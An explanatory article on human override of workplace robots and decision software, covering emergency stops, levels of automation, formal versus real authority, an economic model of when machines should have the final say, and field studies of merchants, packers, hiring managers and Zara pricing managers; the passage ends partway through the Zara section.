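# Human override and control in automated workplaces as robots improve

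## What does it mean for a worker to control or override a machine?

Human override is the power of a person to stop, reject, change or replace what a machine is doing or has decided. "Machine" here covers both physical robots and software that schedules, sorts or decides. Workplaces have had a simple form of override, a switch within the operator's reach, for as long as they have had powered machinery. The subject has grown because machines now make choices as well as movements. A warehouse robot selects which parcel to lift and where to put it, and scheduling software decides who works on Saturday. When a worker disagrees with such a choice, someone has to decide whether the machine's choice stands. A worker has an *override right* if the employer, a contract or the law recognises that the worker may intervene. Engineers have studied override since the 1970s as a division of work between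 operator and computer, while economists have studied the broader question of who in an organisation really decides.

### A parcel-sorting cell

In a hypothetical parcel depot, a robot arm works behind a fence. A belt brings it parcels, a camera reads each label, and software picks one of twenty outbound cages. The arm lifts the parcel with a suction gripper and drops it into the cage, moving one every four seconds, or about 900 an hour. The robot has the standard parts listed in the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator: an arm, a controller, a tool on the end of the arm, and a teach pendant, which is a portable unit for programming the robot by hand.

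Three people help run the cell. The operator stands by the fence, clears jams and deals with parcels that the arm sets aside. The shift supervisor is responsible for this cell and several others, and for making sure the lorries leave on time. The remote specialist works for the company that installed the cell and can see its camera feed and software logs from an office in another city.

One evening the arm starts putting a hospital's parcels into the cage for ordinary business deliveries, and the operator notices. The operator's options depend on which forms of control the depot has given to whom.

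| Form of control | What the person decides | In the parcel cell |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | What the machine aims at and what it may never do | The supervisor gives medical parcels priority and caps the weight the arm may lift |
| Approving before action | Whether a proposed action goes ahead | The arm waits over a torn label until the operator confirms the cage |
| Stopping | Only that the machine halts | The operator hits the red button |
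| Rejecting a decision | That the machine's choice does not stand | The operator marks the cage as wrong and the parcel goes to a holding shelf |
| Changing a decision | What the machine does instead | The operator enters the right cage and the arm uses it |
| Taking over | Each step of the task itself | The operator sorts by hand, or the specialist steers the gripper |
| Authorising a restart | Whether and when the machine resumes | The supervisor releases the cell once the operator has found the fault |

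These powers differ widely in how many decisions they affect and in how much the person has to know. A supervisor who changes the priority rule alters thousands of later decisions without touching the cell, while an operator who rejects a decision alters only that one. A worker can stop a machine with almost no knowledge, but has to believe the machine is wrong to reject its decision and has to have a better answer to change it.

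A worker who goes inside the fence while the robot arm has power follows a strict procedure for controlling it. According to OSHA, the robot is usually put into manual mode, which limits it to 250 millimetres a second, and the worker holds an enabling device with three positions. The arm can move only while the worker keeps the device in the middle position, so letting go or clenching in alarm stops it. Robot engineers also follow a principle OSHA calls single point of control, which means that when one source has the power to start the robot's motion, no other source can override it. A remote specialist therefore cannot set the arm moving while the operator stands beside it with the pendant, the handheld control. Remote steering, which is also used in driverless vehicle fleets, makes it more important that everyone knows who has control at a given moment.

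### Why an emergency stop is not a right to object

The red emergency stop button is there to protect people from injury. According to the *Safety manual for robot* (2020) from ABB, a large maker of industrial arms, it is meant to avert an actual or impending emergency, and a single human action must be enough to trigger it. An older ABB manual defines the emergency stop as a condition that "overrides all other robot controls" and cuts the drive power to the arm. Machinery law generally requires such a stop, and employers also write it into their own rules. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, for instance, requires every robot cell to have an emergency stop that is independent of its protective stop, which is the kind triggered by a light curtain or floor mat when somebody comes too close.

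The emergency stop button halts the machine but doesn't change the decision the operator disputes. If the operator presses it because hospital parcels are going into the wrong cage, the arm stops, but the routing software stays the same, and the next hospital parcel goes into the same cage after the restart. To contest the routing, the operator needs a way to report that the decision is wrong and why, and someone with the authority to rule on it. Passing a case on in this way is called *escalation*. A depot can fit an excellent emergency stop to every cell and still give its workers no say in what the cells do. If the button is their only means of objecting, operators must either halt a flow of 900 parcels an hour to save one parcel or let that parcel be misrouted.

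The consequences of error also differ. A needless emergency stop loses a few minutes of output, while a missed one can lead to someone losing a hand, so it makes sense to let anybody press the button on slight suspicion. A worker who rejects a routing may be overruling a correct decision and delaying the parcel. Whether workers should have that power depends partly on how good their judgement is compared with the machine's, which is not a consideration in designing an emergency stop.

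ABB also treats stopping and restarting as separate steps. Releasing the stop button only permits a restart, and someone must first inspect the machinery to find out why it stopped. Workers may have to do this inspection under time pressure, which OSHA lists among the sources of robot hazards and says is sometimes self-imposed. In one of OSHA's accident cases, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was still in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent a signal to resume, which no one was in a position to withhold, and the arm struck the worker. Some robots that share space with people are designed to restart on their own once their sensors confirm that the area is empty. A depot therefore has to decide separately who may stop the machine and who may authorise a restart.

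### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers use *levels of automation* to describe how much a computer does and how much it leaves to a person. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person.

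Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of an operator's silence. An operator who looks away at level 5 holds up the belt, because the machine waits for approval, whereas at level 6 the machine goes ahead with every action the operator does not veto. This is worse in the parcel cell, where allowing more than about four seconds for each veto would make parcels pile up.

Sheridan used the term *supervisory control* for work in which a person monitors machines and occasionally intervenes instead of doing the task. Much, but not all, of the operator's shift at the parcel cell fits that description, and a single number from one to ten describes the cell badly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this problem by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to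 a different extent.

When a parcel has a clean label, the parcel cell does all four steps without help. The camera reads the address, the software matches it to a route and chooses the cage, and the arm moves the parcel. When the label is torn, the camera reads what it can and the software ranks the likely addresses, but the decision drops to level 5, where the software proposes a cage and waits for the operator's approval before the arm moves the parcel. When a box is leaking, the camera detects the wet patch, but the operator decides what to do and carries the box away by hand. All three parcels may come through within a minute.

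The stages also help to locate a mistake. If the camera has misread a postcode, the operator can correct the reading and the routing software can do the rest. If the label is fine but the hospital has moved its loading bay, the fault is in the analysis, and correcting one parcel will not fix the next. An interface that offers only "accept" or "reject" at the decision stage gives the operator the same two options for both faults. It also adds to the operator's work. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination, and here the operator has to keep track of which parcels are waiting for an answer, which nobody at the depot had to do before the arm arrived.

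### Formal and real authority

A level of automation describes how a system works from day to day, but it does not establish whether a person with the right to overrule the machine can do so. In organisational economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over a decision.

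They had people in mind, such as boards and managers, or supervisors and workers. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can always overrule the proposal. Either of them may fail to learn what the possible projects are worth. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, the projects look alike to the superior, and at least one of them is seriously harmful. She therefore does best to accept the proposal, as long as her aims and the subordinate's overlap to some degree. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal right to decide. If neither is informed, the subordinate says so and they do nothing.

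In the depot, the operator is the superior and the routing software is the subordinate. The depot's rules allow the operator to overrule any routing, but the operator sees only a box and a cage number, not the address record, the route plan or the software's confidence level. Suppose the operator independently knows the right cage for 10 parcels in 100, and the software finds it for 95 in 100 whether or not the operator knows it. The operator's own judgement then settles 10 parcels. Of the other 90, the software finds the right cage for 85 or 86, and the operator accepts its routing. For the remaining four or five, neither the operator nor the software can identify the right cage, and the parcel should go to the holding shelf. The operator therefore has formal authority over all 100 parcels but real authority over only 10.

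Those last few parcels reach the shelf only if the software signals that it can't determine their cage. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model likewise reveals a lack of information. If the software always produces a cage number, it will send those parcels through with the rest, and the operator can't tell them apart.

This rubber-stamping is a sensible response to what the operator can see, not laziness, and a sterner instruction to "stay in control" would not change that. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority further towards the subordinate, because the superior has less time to find things out. Both are present in the depot, where the supervisor has several cells to watch and the operator has four seconds to respond. A screen that showed the address as the camera read it, the second most likely cage and the software's confidence would increase the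 operator's real authority more than another rule would.

The analogy with a human subordinate is imperfect. In the model, the subordinate has private interests, such as an easier job or a better career, and so may propose something the superior would not want. Routing software has no such interests, but somebody chose the target it is built to meet. If the installer tuned it for parcels per hour, its proposals will favour speed, and whether the operator can safely accept them depends on how far the operator's aims agree with the installer's. Real authority can shift to people as well as to software. The supervisor may formally decide when the cell restarts, but the remote specialist has the logs, and a supervisor without them will usually take the specialist's word.

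Researchers studying AI at work have paid this subject little attention. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviews 120 papers on technology and workplace design, of which 14 deal with who holds decision authority and 87 with workers' psychological and social conditions. These counts are rough, because the papers came from a single database and the author devised the categories, but the imbalance is large.

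### What workplace robots can do in late 2026

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years ago, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed over 600,000 new robots during the year, 59% of them in China. The federation, a trade body, forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

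Most depots would look for their machines in separate statistics on service robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts 117,500 robots sold for transport and logistics in 2025, up 21%. The federation does not scale these figures up from its sample of 238 suppliers to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher.

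General-purpose robots have reached production lines, but in very small numbers. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, roughly one for every 85 industrial robots installed. The International Federation of Robotics describes most of their current uses as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) that research institutions and companies bought many of the humanoids to generate training data for AI models. Carmakers, among the most eager early buyers, were running pilots with a few to a few dozen robots in a plant.

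The work that people still do around robots is mostly irregular. OSHA points out that a robot arm's movements are predictable as long as the item and the surroundings stay the same, but parcels vary. Better machine vision and AI let robots handle more of that variety, but people still have to program them, free them when they jam and repair them. These tasks are also dangerous. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. The operator of the parcel cell spends most of the shift outside the fence and goes in when something has gone wrong.

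## When should the machine have the final say?

An operator's accuracy depends on how closely they look at each parcel, and operators have less reason to look when their judgement seldom decides the outcome. A depot that cared only about accuracy might give each decision to whichever of the operator and the software was right more often, but that choice could itself change the operator's accuracy. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, built a small model of this problem from Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority. In their model, a machine gathers information on the firm's behalf, and the firm decides whether the machine or the worker should have formal authority, or the final say.

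### The firm, the worker and the machine

When the robot arm sets aside a damaged or badly labelled parcel, the operator can repack it, send it on as it is, return it to the sender or leave it on the holding shelf. The firm wants whichever option gets the parcel delivered most cheaply. The operator cares about that too, but also about avoiding heavy lifting and getting home on time, and so may favour a different option.

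| Option | Value to the firm | Value to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's favourite | B | βb |
| The worker's favourite | αB | b |
| The holding shelf | 0 | 0 |
| A harmful choice | A large loss | A large loss |

The numbers α and β measure alignment and lie between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8, the worker's favourite option gives the firm 80% of the most it could get. If β is 0.5, the firm's favourite gives the worker half of what the worker's own favourite would.

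As in Aghion and Tirole's model, picking an option blindly is so risky that both sides would rather do nothing, which here means using the shelf. The machine identifies the firm's favourite option with probability E, its reliability, and otherwise gives no answer. The worker chooses effort e, which is also the probability of learning what the options are worth. The worker's disutility from effort, g(e), rises more and more steeply with e.

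The firm first gives the final say to either the worker or the machine. The worker, who knows E, then decides how hard to try. The side without the final say shares what it has found in a form the other can verify, and the side with the final say picks an option.

### Why the worker tries less when the machine decides

Under worker authority, a worker who has found out what the options are worth takes the worker's favourite. A worker who hasn't follows the machine if it has an answer and uses the shelf if it doesn't. The payoffs are:

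- Firm: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Worker: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

Under machine authority, the machine's answer stands whenever it has one, and the worker's findings count only in the remaining cases:

- Firm: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Worker: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Differentiating the worker's payoff with respect to e gives that point for each arrangement, where g′(e) is the cost of the last bit of effort:

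- Worker authority: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b
- Machine authority: g′(e) = (1 − E)b

A worker with the final say gains b from knowing the options but gives up the machine's advice, which was worth Eβb on average. A worker without the final say gains b only when the machine has no answer. Since β is at most 1, the second worker's average gain is never larger than the first's net gain, so workers try less hard, or at most equally hard, when the machine decides. Athey and colleagues call this falling asleep at the wheel. Effort also drops under both arrangements as E rises, because workers can rely more on a better machine.

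### A worked example

Suppose the cost of effort is e²/2, with B = 100, b = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The firm's and the worker's payoffs can be on different scales because b matters only relative to the cost of effort. Since the marginal cost of effort is e, effort is 1 − 0.5E when the worker decides and 1 − E when the machine does.

If a machine is 90% reliable and the worker has the final say, the worker makes an effort of 0.55. In 55% of cases the worker picks a favourite worth 80 to the firm, which adds 44 on average. In the other 45%, the machine has an answer worth 100 nine times out of ten, which adds 40.5, for a total of 84.5. If the machine has the final say, its answers add 90. The worker's effort falls to 0.1, so the worker picks a favourite in only a tenth of the remaining cases, which adds 0.8 and brings the firm's total to 90.8.

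| Machine reliability E | Effort, worker decides | Effort, machine decides | Firm's payoff, worker decides | Firm's payoff, machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1 | – | 80 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 73.1 | 70.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 84.5 | 90.8 |

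A firm that has to use a machine should give it the final say once its reliability reaches two-thirds. A firm that can choose should have no machine until reliability reaches 75%, and then put the machine in charge. Without a machine, the worker makes full effort and always finds an option worth 80. With a mediocre machine, the worker is less attentive, and the machine's answers don't make up for the loss. If the worker keeps the final say, installing a machine is better than having none only once reliability reaches 80%.

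That leap depends on the worker being flawless when working alone. If b is 0.8 instead of 1, an unaided worker learns the options' values in only 80% of cases, and the firm gets 64. A machine is then worth using under worker authority once its reliability reaches 0.3. From 0.3 to two-thirds, it is best for the machine to advise and the worker to decide, and above two-thirds the machine should decide. The switching point stays at two-thirds because a smaller stake reduces effort in the same proportion under both arrangements.

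To find the switching point in general, set the firm's two payoffs against each other and cancel what they share. Writing e_W for effort under worker authority and e_M for effort under machine authority, the machine should decide when

α(1 − E)e_M ≥ (α − E)e_W.

The left side is what the worker's knowledge adds when it only fills the machine's gaps. The right side is what it adds when the worker can also overrule the machine. If E is at least α, the right side is zero or negative and the machine should always decide. For the quadratic cost used here, with α greater than β, the condition becomes

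E ≥ (2α − 1 − αβ) / (α − β),

which is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds, in the example. Anyone who consults the working paper should know that its simplified condition has the effort ratio upside down. Taken literally, it would put the machine in charge at every level of reliability.

Alignment matters at least as much as reliability in this formula. With β still at 0.5, raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the switching point from 67% to 87.5%. If α is two-thirds or lower, the machine should decide however unreliable it is, provided the firm is using one. If α is 1, the worker should keep the final say until the machine is perfect, because the firm loses nothing when such a worker overrules the machine and gains the worker's extra attention. A depot that changes its bonus scheme to align operators' goals with the firm's therefore strengthens the case for letting them decide.

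At the switching point, E = 2/3, the firm is indifferent between the two arrangements, but the worker is better off with the final say. The worker's payoff, after the cost of effort, is 0.56 with it and 0.39 without it. Athey and colleagues assume that the worker stays in the job either way. If the firm had to make up the difference in pay, it would wait for a better machine before taking the final say away from the worker.

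### Four kinds of machine

Athey and colleagues sort machines by who should have the final say and whether the firm benefits from making the machine better.

| Type | Final say | Does the firm want a better machine? | When it suits the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Machine | Yes | The machine is close to perfect |
| Augmentation | Worker | Yes | The machine is weak, the worker is well aligned, and effort falls only slightly as the machine improves |
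| Unreliable | Machine | No | The machine is fairly strong, the worker is poorly aligned, and effort falls sharply as the machine improves |
| Antagonistic | Worker | No | The machine is weak, the worker is well aligned, and effort falls sharply as the machine improves |

With the quadratic cost, the firm's payoff dips in the middle of the reliability range, so it should choose either the best machine available or none. It would prefer a less reliable machine to a better one only if the worker's effort fell sharply at some threshold. Suppose instead that full attention costs the worker 0.3 and half attention costs 0.15. Under machine authority, attention brings the worker 1 − E, so the worker is fully attentive while E is below 0.7 and inattentive once it is above. Just below that threshold, the firm gets 70 from the machine and 24 from the alert worker, or 94 in all. With a 90% reliable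 machine and an inattentive worker, it gets 90. The firm should therefore turn down any machine above the threshold unless it is more than 94% reliable. Thresholds like this may be common, since *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also finds that a worker's best choice of how much to delegate and check can jump abruptly.

The antagonistic type keeps workers alert by making suggestions they want to avoid. In the earlier example, where the worker has b = 0.8, the machine is 50% reliable and the worker decides, the firm gets 68. If the machine is retuned so that its suggestions are worth 80 to the firm instead of 100 and almost nothing to the worker (β falls from 0.5 to 0.1), the firm gets 70.4. The worker's effort rises from 0.6 to 0.76 because failing to find the answer now means accepting a suggestion the worker dislikes.

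A machine needn't be biased to antagonise someone into working harder. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Athey's example of a hiring manager who prefers candidates who look like the manager. An unbiased machine would antagonise this manager into reading every application to build a case for the favoured candidates. The manager would work harder, but the firm would get no closer to unbiased hiring. If the firm instead let the machine overrule the manager, the manager would be unmotivated.

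### Do people really slacken off?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the effort prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew the applicants' real scores. One group worked unaided. The others had recommendations from an AI and knew how accurate it was: about 75%, about 85%, or over 99%. The recruiters always had the final say and earned a bonus for accuracy.

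Unaided recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application and got 72.3% right. Using the 75%-accurate AI added about ten seconds and raised their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Using the 85%-accurate AI added no measurable time and raised accuracy by 2.1 points. Recruiters followed the better AI 74% of the time and the worse one 53% of the time. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

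The gap in time spent is much clearer, and it fits the idea that people try less when the machine is better. It doesn't fit the model exactly, because the model predicts the most effort with no machine at all, whereas these recruiters spent longest with a mediocre one. Perhaps they took time to question recommendations they doubted. The experiment is better evidence for giving the machine the final say than for using a worse one. Recruiters with the 85% AI got only about 74% right, so the firm would have gained about 11 percentage points by letting the AI decide alone. Even those with the near-perfect AI reached only about 85%, because they kept overruling it.

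### Where the model's assumptions matter

**Known reliability.** In the model, the worker knows the machine's reliability, E, exactly. Suppose instead that a depot's machine is 50% reliable but the operator believes it is 90% reliable. Under machine authority, the operator's effort drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and the firm's payoff falls from 70 to 54. Under worker authority, the payoff falls only from 72.5 to 66.5, so doubt about what workers believe is a reason to leave them the final say. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a related result in a model where a worker with limited time chooses between doing each project well and doing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always raises their joint output. If the worker overrates it, a better AI can lower their output over some range, and if the worker underrates it, output still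 rises but more slowly. Firms may not know E either, so *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) continuously adjusts the machine's authority as evidence comes in.

The earlier ranking assumes that the machine indicates when it has no answer. Routing software that always produces a cage number doesn't do this. Suppose the 90% machine makes a harmful choice in the remaining 10% of cases instead of giving no answer, and each such choice costs the firm 200. Machine authority is then worth 90 − 20 = 70, while worker authority is worth at least 75.5, because a worker who knows the options can catch the mistake. This reverses the ranking at 90% reliability, even though the machine is right as often as before. A firm considering giving a machine the final say should therefore find out both how often the machine has the answer and what it does when it doesn't.

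The model assumes that decisions take no time, but the parcel cell has four seconds per parcel. Suppose the firm loses 5 points each time it waits for the worker. It always waits under worker authority, but under machine authority it waits only when the machine has no answer, so the switching point falls from 67% to 50%. Each point lost to delay lowers the switching point by about 3.3 percentage points, so machine authority can be the better choice for fast work even when the machine is mediocre.

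A depot makes thousands of decisions a day, and some are much easier for the machine than others. If half the parcels have clean labels, which the machine handles with 95% reliability, and half have torn ones, which it handles with 40% reliability, its average is 67.5%. That is just over the switching point, so a manager who looked only at the average would let the machine decide everything, for a payoff of 82. Giving the worker the final say on torn labels raises the payoff to 83.6. Switching the machine off for torn labels, so that the worker can't rely on it, raises it to 87.6. Athey and colleagues allow for this split, since the firm can make the final say depend on anything both sides can observe. Letting the machine decide the cases in which it is confident and sending the rest to people is called *selective automation*. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a literature review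 by Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), reports a 2025 finding by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky that once a firm has divided cases this way, also showing people the AI's predictions adds little. People responded too weakly to the predictions, and they tried less hard when a prediction was confident.

A worker can try hard and still combine the evidence badly. An operator and a camera that both read the same smudged postcode will often make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A person who overlooks this counts the shared evidence twice, and neither more effort nor paying people to check would fix that kind of error. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) works out when the error makes a person and an AI together less accurate than the person alone, and finds that a more capable AI can make the pair worse. GPT-4o alone was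 more accurate than the pair. A rule that adjusted how far people trusted the AI recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy.

### When partial automation is cheapest

Athey and colleagues assume that making a machine more reliable costs the firm nothing, so in their model the firm's only reason to stop short of a perfect machine is the effect a perfect one would have on the worker. In practice, the last few points of accuracy cost the most. Li and colleagues ask how much of a task a firm should automate when it has to pay for accuracy, and they estimate the answer for visual tasks such as inspecting goods or reading scans.

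In Li and colleagues' framework, a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to build. A more accurate system saves more labour but needs more training data, more computing and a larger model. To convert accuracy into labour saved, they use entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty has to be removed to reach an answer. Identifying one species among 500 involves far more uncertainty than judging whether a part is cracked. They assume that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a worker has to remove, so an AI that removes 80% of it saves 80% of the worker's time on the visual part of the task. The assumption has some support from laboratory studies, in which people's reaction times rise linearly with the uncertainty of the choice.

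The cost estimates come from an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations, varying the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model. On their fitted curve, a small system choosing between two categories saves 80% of the labour, and one with four times the data, five times the training steps and 20 times the model size saves 91%. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises the saving from 35% to 75%. Further savings become expensive sooner for simple tasks, but by then the machine already does most of the work.

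Li and colleagues then surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers in particular occupations typically make errors. They used GPT-4o to break tasks into separate visual judgements, which researchers then checked. They combined this information with US wage and employment data to get costs and savings for 420 tasks.

| Who shares the AI system | Pay worth automating fully | Pay worth automating partly | Pay not worth automating |
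|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the pay for the visual part of these tasks. If each firm has to build its own system, over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, mainly because most firms are small and can't spread the cost of an engineering team over enough work. Most of the automation that is still worthwhile is partial. Once everyone shares a system, partial automation almost disappears. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their figures support this only where firms can't share. They note that firms can already rent language models by use, but that systems built for one industry are still generally unavailable. A small depot's best choice could therefore go from no automation to full automation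 when a supplier starts selling parcel-reading software to the whole trade, even if the underlying technology hasn't improved.

Some tasks will take longer to automate. Airport security screeners spend 24% of their working time on visual tasks, mostly sorting images into a handful of categories, and almost all of that work could be automated if whole industry groups shared systems. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks with about 250 categories, and it would be cost-effective to automate less than half of that work, and none of it fully.

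The estimates rest on the strong assumptions that wages and the list of tasks stay fixed, AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, and accuracy beyond the human level has no value. The survey dates from late 2023. The share worth automating stays below 4% of all US pay, even when the whole economy shares one system. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) shows that automating one task can also raise the cost of getting people to do another when a firm knows little about which tasks its workers dislike.

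When accuracy is costly, a firm's best choice can be the kind of machine that makes its workers least attentive. In the worked example with b = 1, suppose a machine with reliability E costs the firm E/(1 − E) points, which is 1 point at 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The firm then does best with a machine that is about 89% reliable and has the final say, for a payoff of 81.9 against 80 with no machine. This machine leaves 11% of cases to a worker whose effort has fallen to 0.11, so nearly nine in ten of those cases go to the shelf. Li and colleagues assume that workers handle whatever the machine leaves, and they estimate that partial systems at the scale of an industry group leave people an average of only 6.6% of the visual work. If effort falls as Athey and colleagues predict, much of that remainder won't get done unless the firm finds another way to keep people attentive.

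## Do workers who override machines make better decisions?

In most of the workplaces studied, results were worse on average when people overrode the machine. In some cases people did better, mostly because they had information the software lacked. The main field studies cover a hiring questionnaire, pricing software from around 2010, and stock and packing programs, all older than today's AI models. Newer software uses more information, so people may have fewer chances to improve on it, but their reasons for overriding it have probably changed less.

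It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because only one of the two choices is carried out. If an operator sends a parcel to cage 7 instead of cage 12, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had gone to cage 12. People also tend to step in on difficult cases, which might have gone badly anyway, so comparing overridden decisions with accepted ones doesn't solve the problem. A firm gets a clearer answer by running an experiment.

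### Experiments with merchants and packers

A retailer of replacement car parts tested how letting its merchants override its stock software affected profits. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Merchants increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones.

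A likely reason is that software forecasts demand from past sales, and a new part has little sales history. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when its water pump tends to fail, long before that shows up in the sales figures. If a part has sold steadily for ten years, the figures contain most of what anyone could know about demand, and a merchant who adjusts the forecast is more likely to make it worse. The retailer could therefore let merchants override decisions on products with growing sales and leave the others to the software.

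Software at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Some did so because they had spotted a better solution, and others because they couldn't follow the instructions exactly or didn't want to.

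Sun and colleagues changed the software while leaving packers free to choose the box. They trained a model to predict when a packer would probably switch to a larger box, and the software adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new software. Among the packages the model flagged, the new software reduced the share that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

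This trial tested a change to the software, so it doesn't show how often the packers were right. It does suggest that a firm shouldn't count every override as a mistake. The box that the software calculates to be the tightest fit is a poor choice if the packer has to rearrange the contents repeatedly to close it. Alibaba's original software was focused on space and tended not to account for such difficulties, which the company could find by looking at where packers departed from the software's instructions.

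### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Without an experiment, researchers can compare people who override often with people who seldom do. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (most promising), yellow or red. The firms' 445 hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred.

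The ratings contained useful information. After a site adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 26% longer, after accounting for differences between sites and changes over time. This mattered to the firms because half their workers left within 99 days, and the first weeks of that time were paid training.

For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Hiring the yellow applicant over the four remaining greens makes four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have made 16, because each would have been chosen over eight better-rated people. The manager's exception rate is therefore 4/16,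 or 25%, close to the average of 22% in the data.

A manager who learns a lot from interviews should make many exceptions and hire well, but a manager who favours certain kinds of people, or is overconfident about reading candidates, will also make many exceptions and will hire badly. Hoffman and colleagues found that when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, that manager's hires stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time. Sites where managers made more exceptions also benefited less from the test, which increased length of stay by only about 9% at a site with an exception rate one standard deviation above average.

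These managers could have been choosing people who left sooner but worked faster. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign of this. They also followed applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. These greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, which could be due to chance.

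The firms didn't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such refusals are less likely to explain the hire. They couldn't tell whether managers overruled the test out of favouritism or overconfidence, which call for different remedies. A firm might tie a biased manager's pay to how long recruits stay, but an overconfident manager also needs to hear how past choices turned out. The managers in this study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be more useful when they hire for skilled jobs or teamwork.

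### Old habits at Zara

At the Spanish fashion chain Zara, one manager in each country had the final say on clearance-sale prices. Software recommended prices that would maximise revenue, and the managers had the same goal, as their incentive pay was proportional to revenue. The software had increased clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries, but in the winter 2010 sale the managers often rejected the recommended price, usually in favour of a lower one.

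| Manager's decision | Countries where Zara owned the stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the software | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, link these overrides to the managers' earlier rule of thumb. Managers used to divide the remaining stock by current weekly sales to estimate when it would run out, and they cut the price if that was after the end of the sale. This rule clears the stock but can bring in less money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and would sell 80 at €50 or all 100 at €35. The higher price brings in €4,000 and the lower one €3,500, so the shop earns more by leaving 20 coats unsold.

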